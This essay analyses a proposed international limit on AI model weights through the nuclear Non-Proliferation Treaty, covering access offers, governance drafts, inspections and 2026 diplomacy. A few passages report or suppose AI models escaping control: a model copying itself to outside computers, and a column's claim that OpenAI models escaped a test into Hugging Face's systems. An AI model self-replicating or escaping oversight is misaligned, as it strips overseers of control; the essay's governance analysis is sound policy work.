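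A more modest promise might be easier to get. The leading states could keep the right to withhold new models but guarantee that a version already in service would stay available for, say, five years. A hospital or a tax office needs its system to keep working more than it needs the latest one. The guarantee wouldn't help a bank defend itself against attackers with newer tools, the danger that worried the regulators in April.

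### How the offers compare

The nuclear record suggested four tests for a promise of technology, and the same tests work here.

| Offer | Useful? | Reliable in a dispute? | Builds local capacity? | Avoids spreading danger? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | Very, for people who are online and can afford it | No, unless outsiders share control over ending it | Some, for people who build applications | Mostly, while the safeguards hold |
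| Supervised local copy | Very, for countries with a data centre | Only if it runs without the supplier's permission | Yes, in running large models | Uncertain against a determined government |
| Chips | Yes, with skilled staff | Yes, until they need replacing | Yes, more than any other offer | Only under inspection |
| Cloud computing credits | Yes, with skilled staff | No | Yes, while they last | Mostly, if the provider monitors use |
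| Published older or smaller models | Yes, for most everyday work | Yes, permanently | Yes | Only if the safety tests are good |
| Money | Yes, for almost anything | Seldom, unless a fund owns the assets | Depends on how the recipient spends it | Mostly |
| Training | Yes, alongside other offers | Yes | Yes, if people stay | Mostly |
| American AI Exports Program | Yes, for buyers who can pay | No more than US export policy | Some | Depends on the licence and contract |

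Training people is the best offer on every measure, but nobody would give up much for that alone. Among the larger offers, the safest tend to be the easiest to take away. The most sensible package would include published models below the threshold as a guaranteed minimum that nobody can take away, hosted access to better models with an outside check on any decision to withdraw it, and enough money and training to make both usable.

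### What no offer replaces

Even that package would leave out some of what people get from downloading a model.

One is privacy, since someone who runs a model on their own computer needn't show their questions to anyone. Anthropic keeps the data of Fable 5's customers for 30 days so that it can investigate attempts to defeat the safeguards. That is reasonable for catching criminals, but a foreign health ministry would find it awkward and a foreign army would not accept it. Sealed chips could hide the questions from the provider, but that privacy would reduce control over how the model is used. The systems that detect misuse would have to run inside the sealed area too, and no human could check what they had missed.

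Another is independent inspection. A researcher with the weights can examine the model and publish an unwelcome finding without asking its developer. A treaty could give approved researchers access in a secure room, but someone would have to approve them. ORF Middle East notes that flaws can stay hidden even in a model that anyone can download, because developers usually keep the training data and methods secret.

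The hardest benefit of having the weights to replace is the freedom to change the model. Dennis and colleagues observe that most leading models work best for English speakers, and that local developers may care more about local diseases, crops and languages. A provider can offer to fine-tune its model for them, but it decides which changes to allow, and a government in a dispute with the provider's home country may be refused. A developer who has the weights can make those changes without permission, but anyone who has them can also remove the safeguards. A treaty can preserve this freedom for models below the threshold, but above it the limit is meant to prevent unsupervised changes, so no offer could restore the freedom without defeating the treaty's purpose.

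## What the leading states would have to give up

Even with the best package of access, a few states would own the most capable models and the rest would be their customers. The states without nuclear weapons faced a similar future in 1968. Besides reactors and training, they asked the nuclear powers to work towards giving up their own weapons.

### A duty to negotiate

The nuclear states' promise to work toward disarmament is in Article VI of the NPT. In the text UNODA publishes, each member undertakes "to pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the arms race "at an early date", on nuclear disarmament, and on a treaty for general and complete disarmament. The article sets no deadline for disarmament, and nobody inspects or punishes a state that makes no progress. The non-nuclear states' promise not to build a bomb applied as soon as they joined, and the IAEA checks that they keep it.

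Article VI also applies to all members jointly, so each nuclear power can wait for the others. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, describe an exchange of this kind. An American official said that all five nuclear-weapon states had responsibilities under Article VI and proposed talks among them. A Chinese official replied that the country with the largest arsenal was trying to shift its own responsibility onto others. (He meant the United States, though Russia has slightly more warheads.)

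In 1996 the UN's highest court made the duty sound stricter. The General Assembly had asked it whether using nuclear weapons could ever be lawful. The judges split evenly on whether a state could use them when its survival was at stake, but all of them, including those from the five nuclear-weapon states, agreed on disarmament. The headnote of the International Court of Justice's *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996) describes a duty to negotiate in good faith and "to achieve" nuclear disarmament, so endless negotiation would not be enough. But the opinion was advisory, and the court couldn't order anyone to start talks.

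### Fewer warheads, then more

The number of nuclear warheads fell by more than four-fifths, from about 70,300 in 1986 to about 12,187 at the start of 2026, according to *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025). It is hard to credit Article VI with much of this decline, because arsenals kept growing for 16 years after the treaty took effect, and most of the cuts came in the 1990s, when the Cold War had ended and the US and Russia no longer wanted so many weapons.

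The world's total number of nuclear warheads is still falling only because Russia and the United States are dismantling warheads they had already retired. The number available to armed forces is rising. Kristensen and Korda's *World nuclear forces* (2026) puts it at about 9,745 in January 2026, roughly 130 more than a year earlier. China has around 620 warheads and is expanding its arsenal fastest. France's president ordered an increase in March 2026 and said his government would stop publishing the size of its arsenal. SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that tracks armaments, predicts in *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) that the overall total will soon start to grow too.

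New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, expired on 5 February 2026. It had capped each side at 1,550 deployed long-range warheads. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* notes that this is the first time since 1972 that no treaty caps such weapons. CFR's *Nukes Without Limits* mentions reports that the two governments had agreed to develop a successor, but predicts that both will deploy more weapons even if they succeed.

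### The vote in 1995

The NPT originally gave the states without nuclear weapons one good way to put pressure on the nuclear powers. Article X required the members to decide by majority vote, 25 years after the treaty took effect, whether to extend it indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. The non-nuclear states, which had a huge majority, could have extended it for only five years, for example, and warned the nuclear powers that it would then end unless they disarmed faster.

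On 11 May 1995 the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty extended it indefinitely. The non-nuclear states received two companion decisions, one to strengthen the treaty's five-yearly reviews and one setting out principles and objectives for disarmament. They also got a resolution calling for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. But the text of the extension, which America's Best History reproduces, mentions the two decisions only in its opening clauses and doesn't make the extension depend on them, so the treaty stays in force whether or not anyone keeps those promises.

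The results have been poor. In 1996 diplomats finished the treaty banning nuclear tests that the members had asked for, but it has never entered into force. The Middle East zone has not been created, and the 2015 review failed because of a dispute over holding a conference on it.

The non-nuclear states gave up a recurring chance to bargain in return for promises they couldn't enforce. Their leverage was limited, though, because carrying out a threat to let the treaty lapse would have left their neighbours free to build bombs as well.

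The states without nuclear weapons cannot amend the treaty on their own. Under Article VIII, an amendment needs the approval of a majority of all members, including every nuclear-weapon state and every member that holds a seat on the IAEA's board at the time. Brazil or Japan can therefore have a veto while on the board, but only the five nuclear-weapon states have a permanent one.

### The ban treaty and the 2026 conference

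Many of the excluded states responded by writing a treaty that needed no nuclear power's consent. *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice on nuclear weapons* (2026), a campaigners' account on the Peace and Health Blog, traces the treaty to the court's 1996 opinion. The court had found a duty to negotiate disarmament but no general ban on the weapons, and in 2016 the UN General Assembly voted to negotiate a ban. In July 2017, 122 states adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. It gives no member special status, and a nuclear-armed state may join only if it agrees to destroy its weapons by a deadline.

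No nuclear-armed state has joined the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. Nearly all its members had already renounced nuclear weapons under the NPT, so the treaty has made their complaint about nuclear haves and have-nots more visible without removing any warheads.

The NPT's 2026 review conference ended on 22 May without an agreed document, the third in a row to do so. The immediate cause was a sentence declaring that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Flatoff and Kimball report that the US insisted on keeping the sentence, while Iran rejected it and wanted the document to condemn the attacks on its nuclear sites.

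Observers disagree about why the 11th NPT Review Conference failed to reach consensus. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, attributes the deadlock to a single regional issue. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also blames the nuclear powers for refusing to talk seriously about disarmament. Iran's dispute with the US does seem to have decided the outcome, but the successive drafts support Chatham House. The five nuclear-weapon states, which agreed on little else, worked together to remove specific commitments. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists what had been removed by the final draft, including the call for a successor to New START and the principle that extending the treaty indefinitely doesn't entitle anyone to keep nuclear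 weapons indefinitely.

Many other delegations suspected the five nuclear-weapon states of weakening even a duty to answer questions. Earlier drafts required the five to present progress reports at open, interactive sessions in every review cycle. According to Elbahtimy's *The Anatomy of a Gridlock*, the final draft required this only once, in a "private plenary". If Iran and the US had settled their quarrel, the conference would have adopted a document that required very little of the nuclear powers. The next review conference is in 2031.

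Relying on a vague promise from the leading states to hold an AI agreement together would be risky, even though only North Korea has left the NPT. Most non-nuclear states stayed partly because the treaty kept the bomb from their neighbours. A limit on weights offers less of that reassurance, so countries have more reason to insist on real concessions from the leaders.

### Limits that start with the leaders

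The most direct concession is for the leading states to accept the same limits as everyone else, starting on the same day. A ban on publishing weights isn't enough by itself, because it hardly affects a company that already keeps its weights secret. The rule has to cover something the leaders want to do, such as training a bigger model.

The MIRI draft would require the leading states to accept a cap on training. Scher and colleagues list the loss of America's technological lead among the drawbacks of their plan, along with the loss of useful AI that would never be built. MIRI also suggests reversing the NPT's order of events, so that the leaders begin to restrain themselves before asking anyone else to. The US and China would first pledge not to use AI for things like attacks on critical infrastructure, and would start tracking their own chips. Next they would warn each other of major training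 runs, then negotiate limits on training and test ways to check them. Only after that would other countries join. MIRI starts with these two countries because they lead the world in AI by a wide margin, but Brazil would still benefit from the order.

A less drastic rule would make developers pass a safety test before using a model internally as well as before publishing it. At present a company could judge a model too dangerous to share and still use it to do research or write software faster than its competitors. A company can watch its own staff but not strangers, which is a fair reason to treat the two cases differently. But a model that could escape its operators' control is dangerous wherever it runs, so its owner shouldn't be exempt from the test.

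### A council of two

The MIRI draft gives an Executive Council the power to change the limits. At first, its only members would be the US and China, and its decisions would have to be unanimous. The two countries would set budgets and policies and appoint the head of the technical body that runs the inspections, and each could veto that body's decisions. Every amendment would also need their approval.

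Scher and colleagues would keep the council small because any AI agreement needs these two countries to participate, and because an agreement is easier to adapt if few parties have to consent to each change. They expect the council to add other states with significant power or particular leverage over AI. The Netherlands would be an obvious candidate, since ASML's chipmaking machines come from there. MIRI's summary is less encouraging about expansion, describing a council that "initially and perhaps ultimately" consists of the two.

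The draft AI agreement is less equal than the NPT in how it can be amended. The five nuclear-weapon states can block an amendment to the NPT, but passing one requires a majority of all members. The US and China could amend the AI agreement by themselves. The other members would get a review conference every three years, more often than under the NPT, but the council would still have the final decision on any amendment.

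The council can also rule on disputes. If those rulings must be unanimous too, it could not find the US in violation without the US's own vote. Scher and colleagues rely on rivalry between the US and China to make up for this, since each would use its own intelligence services to watch the other. That might work well for catching an American or Chinese violation, but it would not protect a third country on matters where the two agree. In the 1960s, the US and the Soviet Union agreed on quite a lot about other countries' weapons.

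### Fifty-two per cent

*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by the research group Forethought, proposes sharing votes more widely, though less equally. A group of countries would together build AGI (artificial general intelligence), which Forethought defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful human work more cheaply than people can. Members would agree not to train any AI model with more than 10²⁷ FLOP of computation without the project's approval. The project would be modelled on Intelsat, which countries set up in 1964 to run a global network of communications satellites. Forethought presents the plan tentatively and expects many of its details to be wrong.

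Countries and companies would buy shares in the project. Countries would vote according to their shares, and companies wouldn't vote.

| Holder | Share of the project |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| Eight other founders: Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany | 15% between them |
| All countries "in good standing", whether or not they invest | 10% |
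| Later investors, including companies | 23% |

Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the US could make them alone. Major ones, such as releasing a model's weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The founders, including the US, would have 67% of the votes, just over the two-thirds needed. Non-founders could not block a decision the founders agreed on or pass one the US opposed.

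The American position might be even stronger. If companies bought all of the last 23%, and the project didn't count their non-voting shares, the US would have 52 of 77 votes, which is more than two-thirds. Only the rule about founders would then restrain the US, and Forethought's draft treaty text omits that rule.

A country would be in good standing if it didn't train very large models without permission or attack a member. Countries in good standing would split half of the 10% of profits equally and the other half by population. If about 190 countries qualified, Nigeria would get roughly 0.17% of the profits. In a year when the project earned $1 trillion, that would be about $7 per Nigerian. The US share would be about $1,500 per American, though the US, unlike Nigeria, would have paid for its shares. Nigeria would also get cheap hosted access, but not a board seat, because those are reserved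 for countries that have contributed more than 1% of the investment.

Forethought admits that its choice of founders is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population". It defends the choice by arguing that the likely alternative is an American project, public or private, in which other countries have no say. That is a reasonable argument for Germany to accept the plan, but it is less persuasive to Nigeria, which would have hardly any say either way.

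The plan's physical safeguards are better than its votes, because they would let founders such as the Netherlands do more than vote against a US attempt to seize the project. Half of the computing power would be outside the US, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that shut down the data centres. The project would encrypt the model weights and divide them among the founders, so nobody could use them unless two-thirds of the founders agreed.

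### What the Baruch Plan suggests

The US has offered to share control of a dangerous technology before. Under the Baruch Plan of 1946, an international authority would have taken over the world's uranium and all dangerous nuclear work. The US would have given up its bombs only once the controls were in place. Until then, the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory and stop its own programme while the Americans kept their weapons and know-how. *You need to know about the Baruch Plan*, a post on the website LessWrong, attributes the Soviet refusal to fear of losing the chance to acquire the technology.

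That refusal is why Boudreaux and colleagues, in the 2025 study that Hatz reviews, warn against plans that lock in one side's lead. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, also blame the failure on growing Cold War hostility, worries about sovereignty, too much secrecy and American domestic politics. Even a perfectly balanced plan might have failed, but the Americans could have changed the order of the steps.

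By this standard, the MIRI draft should look better to Beijing than Forethought's project. Under the draft, China would have the same vote as the US, and both would stop large training runs at the same time. Forethought invites China to join but not as a founder, because it assumes that Washington would refuse. It also tells American readers that the plan would let the US "entrench its dominance in AI". That may win support in Washington, but it is close to what Moscow suspected in 1946.

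Neither plan works for India or Brazil, because each would require them to stop first and trust the leading states with the decisions. Boudreaux and colleagues think the great powers are also unlikely to agree on AI until they share an idea of what a stable balance would look like and believe they would all gain from restraint.

### Expiry dates and a duty to publish

The excluded states could ask for the chance to bargain that non-nuclear states gave up in 1995, when they agreed to extend the NPT indefinitely. A weight limit might expire after five years unless a majority of members renewed it, including a majority of those with no leading AI developer. The NPT's original term of twenty-five years would be far too long in a field that changes every few months.

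If the limit is meant to prevent a catastrophe, putting it to a renewal vote is dangerous. A failed vote would end the protection for everyone, so states that feared the catastrophe would never dare to vote no. Letting the leading states' privileges expire while keeping the limit would be safer. For example, if members didn't renew the two-country council after five years, its powers could pass to a larger one.

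Intelsat is an encouraging precedent. It began under a temporary agreement that gave Comsat, the American member, 61% of the votes. When a permanent agreement replaced it in 1973, no member could cast more than 40%. Forethought's proposed treaty copies this approach. It would be temporary, with final arrangements due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. But the US needed partners for its satellites in 1973. A country that already controlled AGI might not need any, so the new terms should take effect before any country reaches that point.

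Letting the limit expire also wouldn't make owners publish weights they prefer to keep secret. Moonshot AI might publish its best model, but OpenAI wouldn't have to. A treaty could therefore oblige developers to publish weights once an independent body judged them safe. This would be a real sacrifice for the leaders, because they could no longer count on selling access to an old model indefinitely. Companies would demand compensation, and governments would probably have to pay it.

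The outcome then depends on who decides whether a model is safe to release. Under Forethought's voting rules, the US could block any release, and it would have a commercial reason to keep judging models unsafe. The MIRI draft lets a technical body test new models, but keeps the detailed results secret unless the body's head decides that publishing them would reduce the risk of extinction. Outsiders couldn't tell whether a refusal was based on safety or self-interest.

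A better clause would give an independent panel a deadline, say six months, and make it publish its reasons as far as safety allowed. The clause shouldn't require release of the weights automatically if the panel missed the deadline, because nobody can recall the weights after a mistaken release, while the panel can later correct a wrongful refusal. Fining the owner for each month of delay it caused would be safer.

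### Who decides in an emergency?

The best argument against sharing control is that it takes time. If a laboratory found that its model had been copying itself to outside computers, a council of 190 governments might not have agreed on an agenda three days later. The NPT reviews are a warning, since a dispute between two members was enough to make four weeks of work by 130 states fail. Forethought worries that an international project could be so bureaucratic that it fell behind competitors or made incompetent decisions and lost control of its AI. More partners also means more people who might leak the weights.

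The NPT reviews failed because they needed consensus, however, and a large body can instead vote by majority or delegate decisions. In the MIRI draft, the head of the technical body may change the training thresholds in an emergency without asking the council, and the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. This would work just as well with a council of 20, because the change takes effect before the council debates it.

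It also helps to make stopping easier than starting, because the urgent decision in an emergency is usually to stop. Forethought's shutdown switches would let founders stop the data centres without a vote, but two-thirds of the founders would have to agree to unlock the weights. One angry government could then switch off a service that hospitals use, so a shutdown by a single member should lapse after a few days unless others support it.

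Some emergencies call for going faster, such as when a hostile state is about to overtake the project. Shared control works less well in these cases, and a government that thinks they are the most likely kind of emergency will want to keep the decision to itself.

### What inspectors could check

| Concession | What other states could check | What they would have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on training | Declared chips, large data centres and their electricity use | That there is no hidden site, and that secret research hasn't made small runs more powerful |
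| Publication of safe models | Whether the weights appeared on time | That the safety test was honest, and that the owner submitted its real model |
| Share of profits | Audited accounts | That companies haven't moved the profits elsewhere |
| Divided weights and shutdown switches | Whether they work in a drill | That nobody kept a complete copy |
| Expiry of privileges | The date and the vote | That the leaders will accept the result |
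| Promise not to use AI against other states | Very little | Nearly everything |

The cap on training is the easiest of the larger concessions to verify. Scher and colleagues would look for chips by following the supply chain, monitoring electricity use and listening to whistleblowers, then put inspectors in the data centres. Baker, who published a study of nuclear inspections in 2023, thinks that checking AI agreements could become about as manageable as checking nuclear ones if inspectors concentrate on hardware. Restrictions on research are much harder to verify, because a better algorithm can be short enough to write in a notebook. The MIRI draft relies on interviews, whistleblowers and national agencies to check compliance with those restrictions.

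Good checks can also stop while a treaty is still in force. New START had inspections and data exchanges, but by 2023, three years before it expired, the US and Russia had stopped publicly exchanging figures on their deployed warheads. A leading AI state could similarly close its data centres to inspectors, and a small country couldn't make it reopen them.

Under the MIRI agreement, a small country might be unable to inspect sites in the leading states. Any member could request a surprise inspection, called a challenge inspection, but the council would have to approve it unanimously, so either the US or China could block an inspection on its own soil. MIRI cites the Chemical Weapons Convention as its model for these inspections, but under the convention an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council vote within 12 hours to stop it. No member requested a challenge inspection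 in the convention's first 25 years, so the rule doesn't guarantee that inspections would happen. Still, copying it would let Kenya send inspectors to a data centre in Virginia, and the leading states would give up little if they intended to comply.

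## Which governments would accept such a bargain

Nobody has yet asked governments to sign a limit on model weights, so none has formally accepted or refused one. The best evidence of how they would respond is what they said about AI in 2026. In that year's main declarations, countries without leading developers asked for access to the technology and a say over its rules, but promised no limits of their own.

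### India's summit declaration

In February 2026 India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, the fourth in a series of international meetings that began in Britain in 2023. India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) published the summit's declaration with a list of endorsers: 90 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund. The US and China endorsed it, as did Russia and Ukraine, and Iran and Israel. Pakistan, Nigeria and South Africa are not on the list.

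Many governments could agree to the text because it commits them to very little. Its main passage on access concerns a voluntary, non-binding charter to promote "foundational AI resources" for all countries, and the endorsers only "take note" of it. They favour open-source applications "where appropriate", which leaves room for a limit on model weights, and on security they mention "industry-led voluntary measures". A government could endorse all of this and later sign or refuse such a limit without contradicting itself.

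The US and Britain both endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, although they had refused to sign the one from the Paris summit a year earlier. *The India AI Impact Summit established an AI governance agenda* (2026), by the think tank Research ICT Africa, welcomes the wider support but calls the commitments "minimal and operationally thin". It also criticises the declaration for including little on how poorer countries would make up their shortage of computing power and capital. According to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026), many people at the summit were nervous that AI would concentrate power further among those who already have it. No leading state made a firm commitment to address that concern.

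### Jaishankar's warning

India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, was blunter on 22 September, when he chaired a meeting in New York of countries from the Global South, a loose term for the developing countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America. He warned that AI must not create new divides, according to Outlook India's *‘Need Greater Inclusion’* (2026). He said the Global South was in the "back row of decision-making" and that its members should share AI tools they had developed themselves (IANS's *EAM Jaishankar calls for strengthening Global South solidarity to face crises* (2026)).

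Four days later he told the UN General Assembly that India believed in "the right of each nation to shape its ecosystem". IANS's *Jaishankar backs national control over AI at UN* (2026) explains that he meant countries should decide for themselves which models to develop and how to use them. That position is hard to reconcile with the MIRI draft, under which American and Chinese inspectors would have to approve a medium-sized training run in Bengaluru. It might be compatible with a narrow ban on publishing a few very dangerous models. Jaishankar didn't mention weights, and he warned about misuse of AI. But India has stayed out of the NPT since 1968 because the treaty divides states into two classes, so its government will probably look first at the voting rules of any AI treaty.

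### A pause that doesn't protect the leaders

Some Indians want limits, provided those in the lead don't profit from them. In *BRICS missed the AI labs slow down warning. India should not*, a column in the newspaper *The Pioneer*, Mithun MK (2026) urges India to open talks with the US, China and other leading states on slowing the development of the most powerful models. The column points out that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have backed a slowdown, and that OpenAI's models escaped from a test in July and got into Hugging Face's live systems.

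The proposed agreement would be temporary, with a fixed date for review. Independent evaluators would work inside the companies, and governments would agree on levels of capability that trigger more testing or a halt. Mithun MK argues in the column that India should demand wider access, public computing power and systems for local languages along with any pause, because a pause without them would preserve the American and Chinese lead and "merely freeze the existing hierarchy".

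In this form, the haves-and-have-nots objection is a demand about terms, made by someone who supports restraint. It also slightly overstates the case against a pause. If the pause applied only above a high level of capability, OpenAI would have to stop while an Indian company well below that level could continue and narrow the gap. The hierarchy would freeze if the Indian company had to stop too, or if it reached the threshold while the leaders remained just above it and could still sell their models. A ban on publishing weights would be worse for India because it wouldn't slow the leaders at all.

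The column does not represent the Indian government, which, according to the column, has never publicly argued that some progress in AI may need to slow. Analysts interviewed for *Global calls to slow AI advancement are growing* (2026), by the Singaporean broadcaster CNA, thought India's more immediate concern was getting more people to use AI and managing the consequences.

### BRICS and Xi's open-source offer

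The leaders of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, met in New Delhi on 12 and 13 September 2026. In their joint declaration (printed by the Chilean outlet El Ciudadano as *BRICS New Delhi Declaration 2026 (Full version english)*, 2026), they ask for "greater and more meaningful participation" by developing countries in global decisions. They also recognise AI's "immense opportunities" for growth (Zhang, *BRICS leaders adopt joint declaration at summit in New Delhi*, 2026). Mithun MK complains that they acknowledged the risks of AI but offered no restraint on the most advanced models.

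The BRICS leaders had been more specific in a separate statement on AI in 2025. They encouraged open-source development "in line with national policies and priorities", which lets any member restrict its own developers. They also said that every country has a right to develop, use and benefit from AI, according to D'Auria, who summarised the statement for the group's Brazilian website. That resembles the right to peaceful nuclear energy in Article IV of the NPT, except that the BRICS countries have given up nothing in return.

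China's president made the most concrete offer at the 2026 summit. In *Full text of Chinese President Xi Jinping's speech at Session II*, Xi (2026) promises that China will be "a pioneer in establishing a BRICS AI open source community". China would also help the other members develop and apply language models, and run training courses. Xi wants a "consensus-based" global framework for AI and says all countries must write the rules.

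An offer like this appeals to any government that lost access to Anthropic's models in June. But Xi did not promise that Chinese companies would keep publishing their best weights, and two months earlier Uren had described signs that Beijing might restrict their release. Making global AI rules by consensus would also help China, because China, like Brazil, would have a veto.

*World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* (China Policy, 2026) reports that Beijing regards American export controls on chips and weights as an attempt to maintain technological hegemony. China would presumably see a weight limit designed in Washington the same way. It would have more reason to accept such a limit if the US capped its own training in return. The two countries could then settle the terms between themselves, which is the outcome India and Brazil have most reason to fear.

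### The World AI Cooperation Organisation

China is also building an institution for countries that want AI but don't want to depend on the US. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries, including Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan, signed an agreement in Shanghai to set up the World AI Cooperation Organisation (Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026)). Eight more countries signed at the end of the month: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam (Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026)). By November the organisation had 38 founding members, and China had become the first to approve the agreement at home, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). The organisation was still preparing to become fully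 operational.

SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), a briefing from a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, describes WAICO as open to any state, with a council of members that makes decisions and a secretariat that carries them out. WAICO will train people, match countries that need AI systems with those that can supply them, and encourage members to build joint open-source projects. Under this description, members get help with AI without having to limit what they train or publish, so WAICO is a better immediate offer than a limit on model weights would be.

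Most of the members are in Asia, Africa and Latin America, including Brazil, South Africa, Kenya and Ethiopia. India, Egypt and the United Arab Emirates, all in BRICS, had not joined by August. An opinion piece, The Week's *The geopolitics of AI* (2026), suggests that India had security concerns and other international ties to consider, and warns that staying out could leave it isolated. Hindustan Times' *Xi's open-source AI pitch* (2026) presents India as preferring a third path between Washington and Beijing. India has fought a war with China, and its rival Pakistan is a founding member, so it has reason not to want its access to AI to depend on an organisation in Shanghai.

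Other members may come to share that worry, since a country that joins the organisation to escape one hierarchy could end up near the bottom of another. SESEC notes that most members have limited technical abilities, and it leaves open whether the organisation will be genuinely pluralist or will spread Chinese standards.

### The Paris, Manchester and UN proposals

Some countries without leading developers also support limits. Outlook India reports that Finland and Norway are leading an effort to increase international oversight of the most advanced models. Several other initiatives from late 2026 would give outsiders better information or a say, but as announced, none guarantees them access to models or chips.

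- **The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security.** Six countries and ten companies signed it on 9 November. They promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web, in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, reports that it sets no deadlines or common risk limits, and that neither the US nor China signed.
- **The Manchester Compact.** Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed this on 30 November in a statement from his office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*. It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Britain will pursue it as president of the G20 in 2027, so India, Brazil and Indonesia would take part in the talks, but most small states would have no seat of their own.
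- **The UN call.** On 23 November the Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked countries to develop a global framework for AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*. A UN process could give every member a seat, though a seat is some way from a veto.

A shared alert could be very useful to a central bank if it warns of a dangerous model before criminals get hold of it, but that is a small benefit in exchange for giving up open weights.

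### When does joining pay?

A government deciding whether to sign a weight limit can compare what it would get as a member with what it would have outside. A simple condition for joining is:

r × A + S + P ≥ O

- A is the value of the access the treaty promises, if the suppliers always keep their promise.
- r is the reliability of that promise, from 0 (worthless) to 1 (certain).
- S is the security the state gains only by joining.
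- P is the value of the penalties it avoids by joining, such as a ban on buying chips.
- O is the value of staying out and continuing to use open weights.

Suppose A is 8, S and P are 1 each, and O is 8. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones.

| Situation | r | P | O | Value of joining | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable promise | 0.6 | 1 | 8 | 6.8 | Stay out |
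| Reliable promise | 0.9 | 1 | 8 | 9.2 | Join |
| Every major publisher of weights has signed | 0.6 | 1 | 3 | 6.8 | Join |
| Heavier penalties for staying out | 0.6 | 3 | 8 | 8.8 | Join |

With O and A both at 8, the state joins once the reliability of the suppliers' promise, r, reaches 0.75. If the suppliers won't raise r above 0.6, they would have to promise more, raising A from 8 to 10, for the state to join. The June cut-off gave every foreign government a reason to lower its estimate of r.

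The third row is the most troubling. The value of open weights to Kenya, O, depends on companies in other countries continuing to publish them. If China and the other countries where major publishers are based sign the treaty, the newest public models start to become outdated and O falls, perhaps to 3. Kenya then joins on terms it would have refused before, because the 6.8 it gets as a member is better than 3. Its signature is voluntary in the legal sense, but it is worse off than before the treaty, when it had 8.

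The last row has a similar problem, because the access is no better and only the punishment for refusing has grown. A government may therefore join because it is too weak to refuse, as well as because it agrees with the terms. Even a count of 150 members wouldn't show whether they joined because they wanted a fair bargain or because the treaty had removed their alternatives.

The order in which countries sign therefore matters a lot. Once O has fallen to 3, the state will join even if it expects the suppliers to deliver only an eighth of what they promise, so the suppliers have little reason to offer more. Countries that depend on open weights should try to settle the terms of access before China signs, or persuade China to make its signature conditional on those terms. Members of the World AI Cooperation Organisation are well placed to ask China for this, though China may prefer to use its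 leverage to get something for itself.

The example also assumes that members would have to stop using weights published by non-members. If the treaty restricted only publishing, Kenya could sign and keep downloading whatever appeared, so it would give up almost nothing. But the drafters would also gain little from its signature, because no Kenyan company is about to publish a leading model. They could get most of what they wanted from the few countries where such companies are based and offer everyone else nothing. Kenya would then lose access to new models without being consulted.

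### Security that outsiders get anyway

Defenders of a weight limit will say that this leaves out the main benefit, which is protection from dangerous models. If the treaty keeps a model that can help design a pathogen off the internet, people in Nigeria are safer. They are just as safe if Nigeria doesn't sign, however. Call this shared security G. It adds the same amount to both sides of the condition:

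r × A + S + P + G ≥ O + G

The two Gs cancel. Nigeria benefits from the treaty's existence, but that benefit gives it no extra reason to join, which is the usual free-rider problem. S should include only security that non-members don't get. That could include early warning of incidents and access for a country's banks to models that find flaws in their software, like the access Project Glasswing gave to a few organisations.

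China is different because the treaty would probably fail without it. Its companies would keep publishing model weights, and the US would be unlikely to restrain its own companies. If nobody gets the shared security unless China signs, China gains all of G by joining, so G counts as part of S for China. That gives China a strong reason to sign if it fears the models, but lets it ask for large concessions if others fear them more.

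G matters for the separate question of whether a state is better off with the treaty than without it. The state in the third row had 8 before the treaty and now has 6.8 plus G, so it is better off if G is more than 1.2. A government that sees open weights mainly as useful tools might put G at 0.5 and resent the treaty. One that believes they could lead to an engineered pandemic might put G at 20 and consider losing some free models a minor loss. Both would sign on the same terms, though only the second would think the treaty had left it better off.

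A belief in severe risk can also affect a state's decision to join if its signature makes the treaty even slightly more likely to work. Suppose that signing would raise the chance of success by ten percentage points, which is a generous estimate for most small states. For the government that puts G at 20, that increase is worth 2. It raises the value of joining from 6.8 to 8.8, which is enough to make the government sign with O still at 8. For the government that puts G at 0.5, the same increase is worth 0.05.

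Many governments may be closer to the second view. Research ICT Africa argues that international discussions of AI safety concentrate on the risks of the most advanced models and neglect harms that are already common in Africa and elsewhere, such as targeted hate, discrimination and damage to elections. A limit on model weights would do little to reduce these harms.

A government that mainly fears a leading laboratory losing control of its own model would also assign a small G to a ban on publishing. It would have the same reason as Mithun MK to ask for limits on what the laboratories themselves may build.
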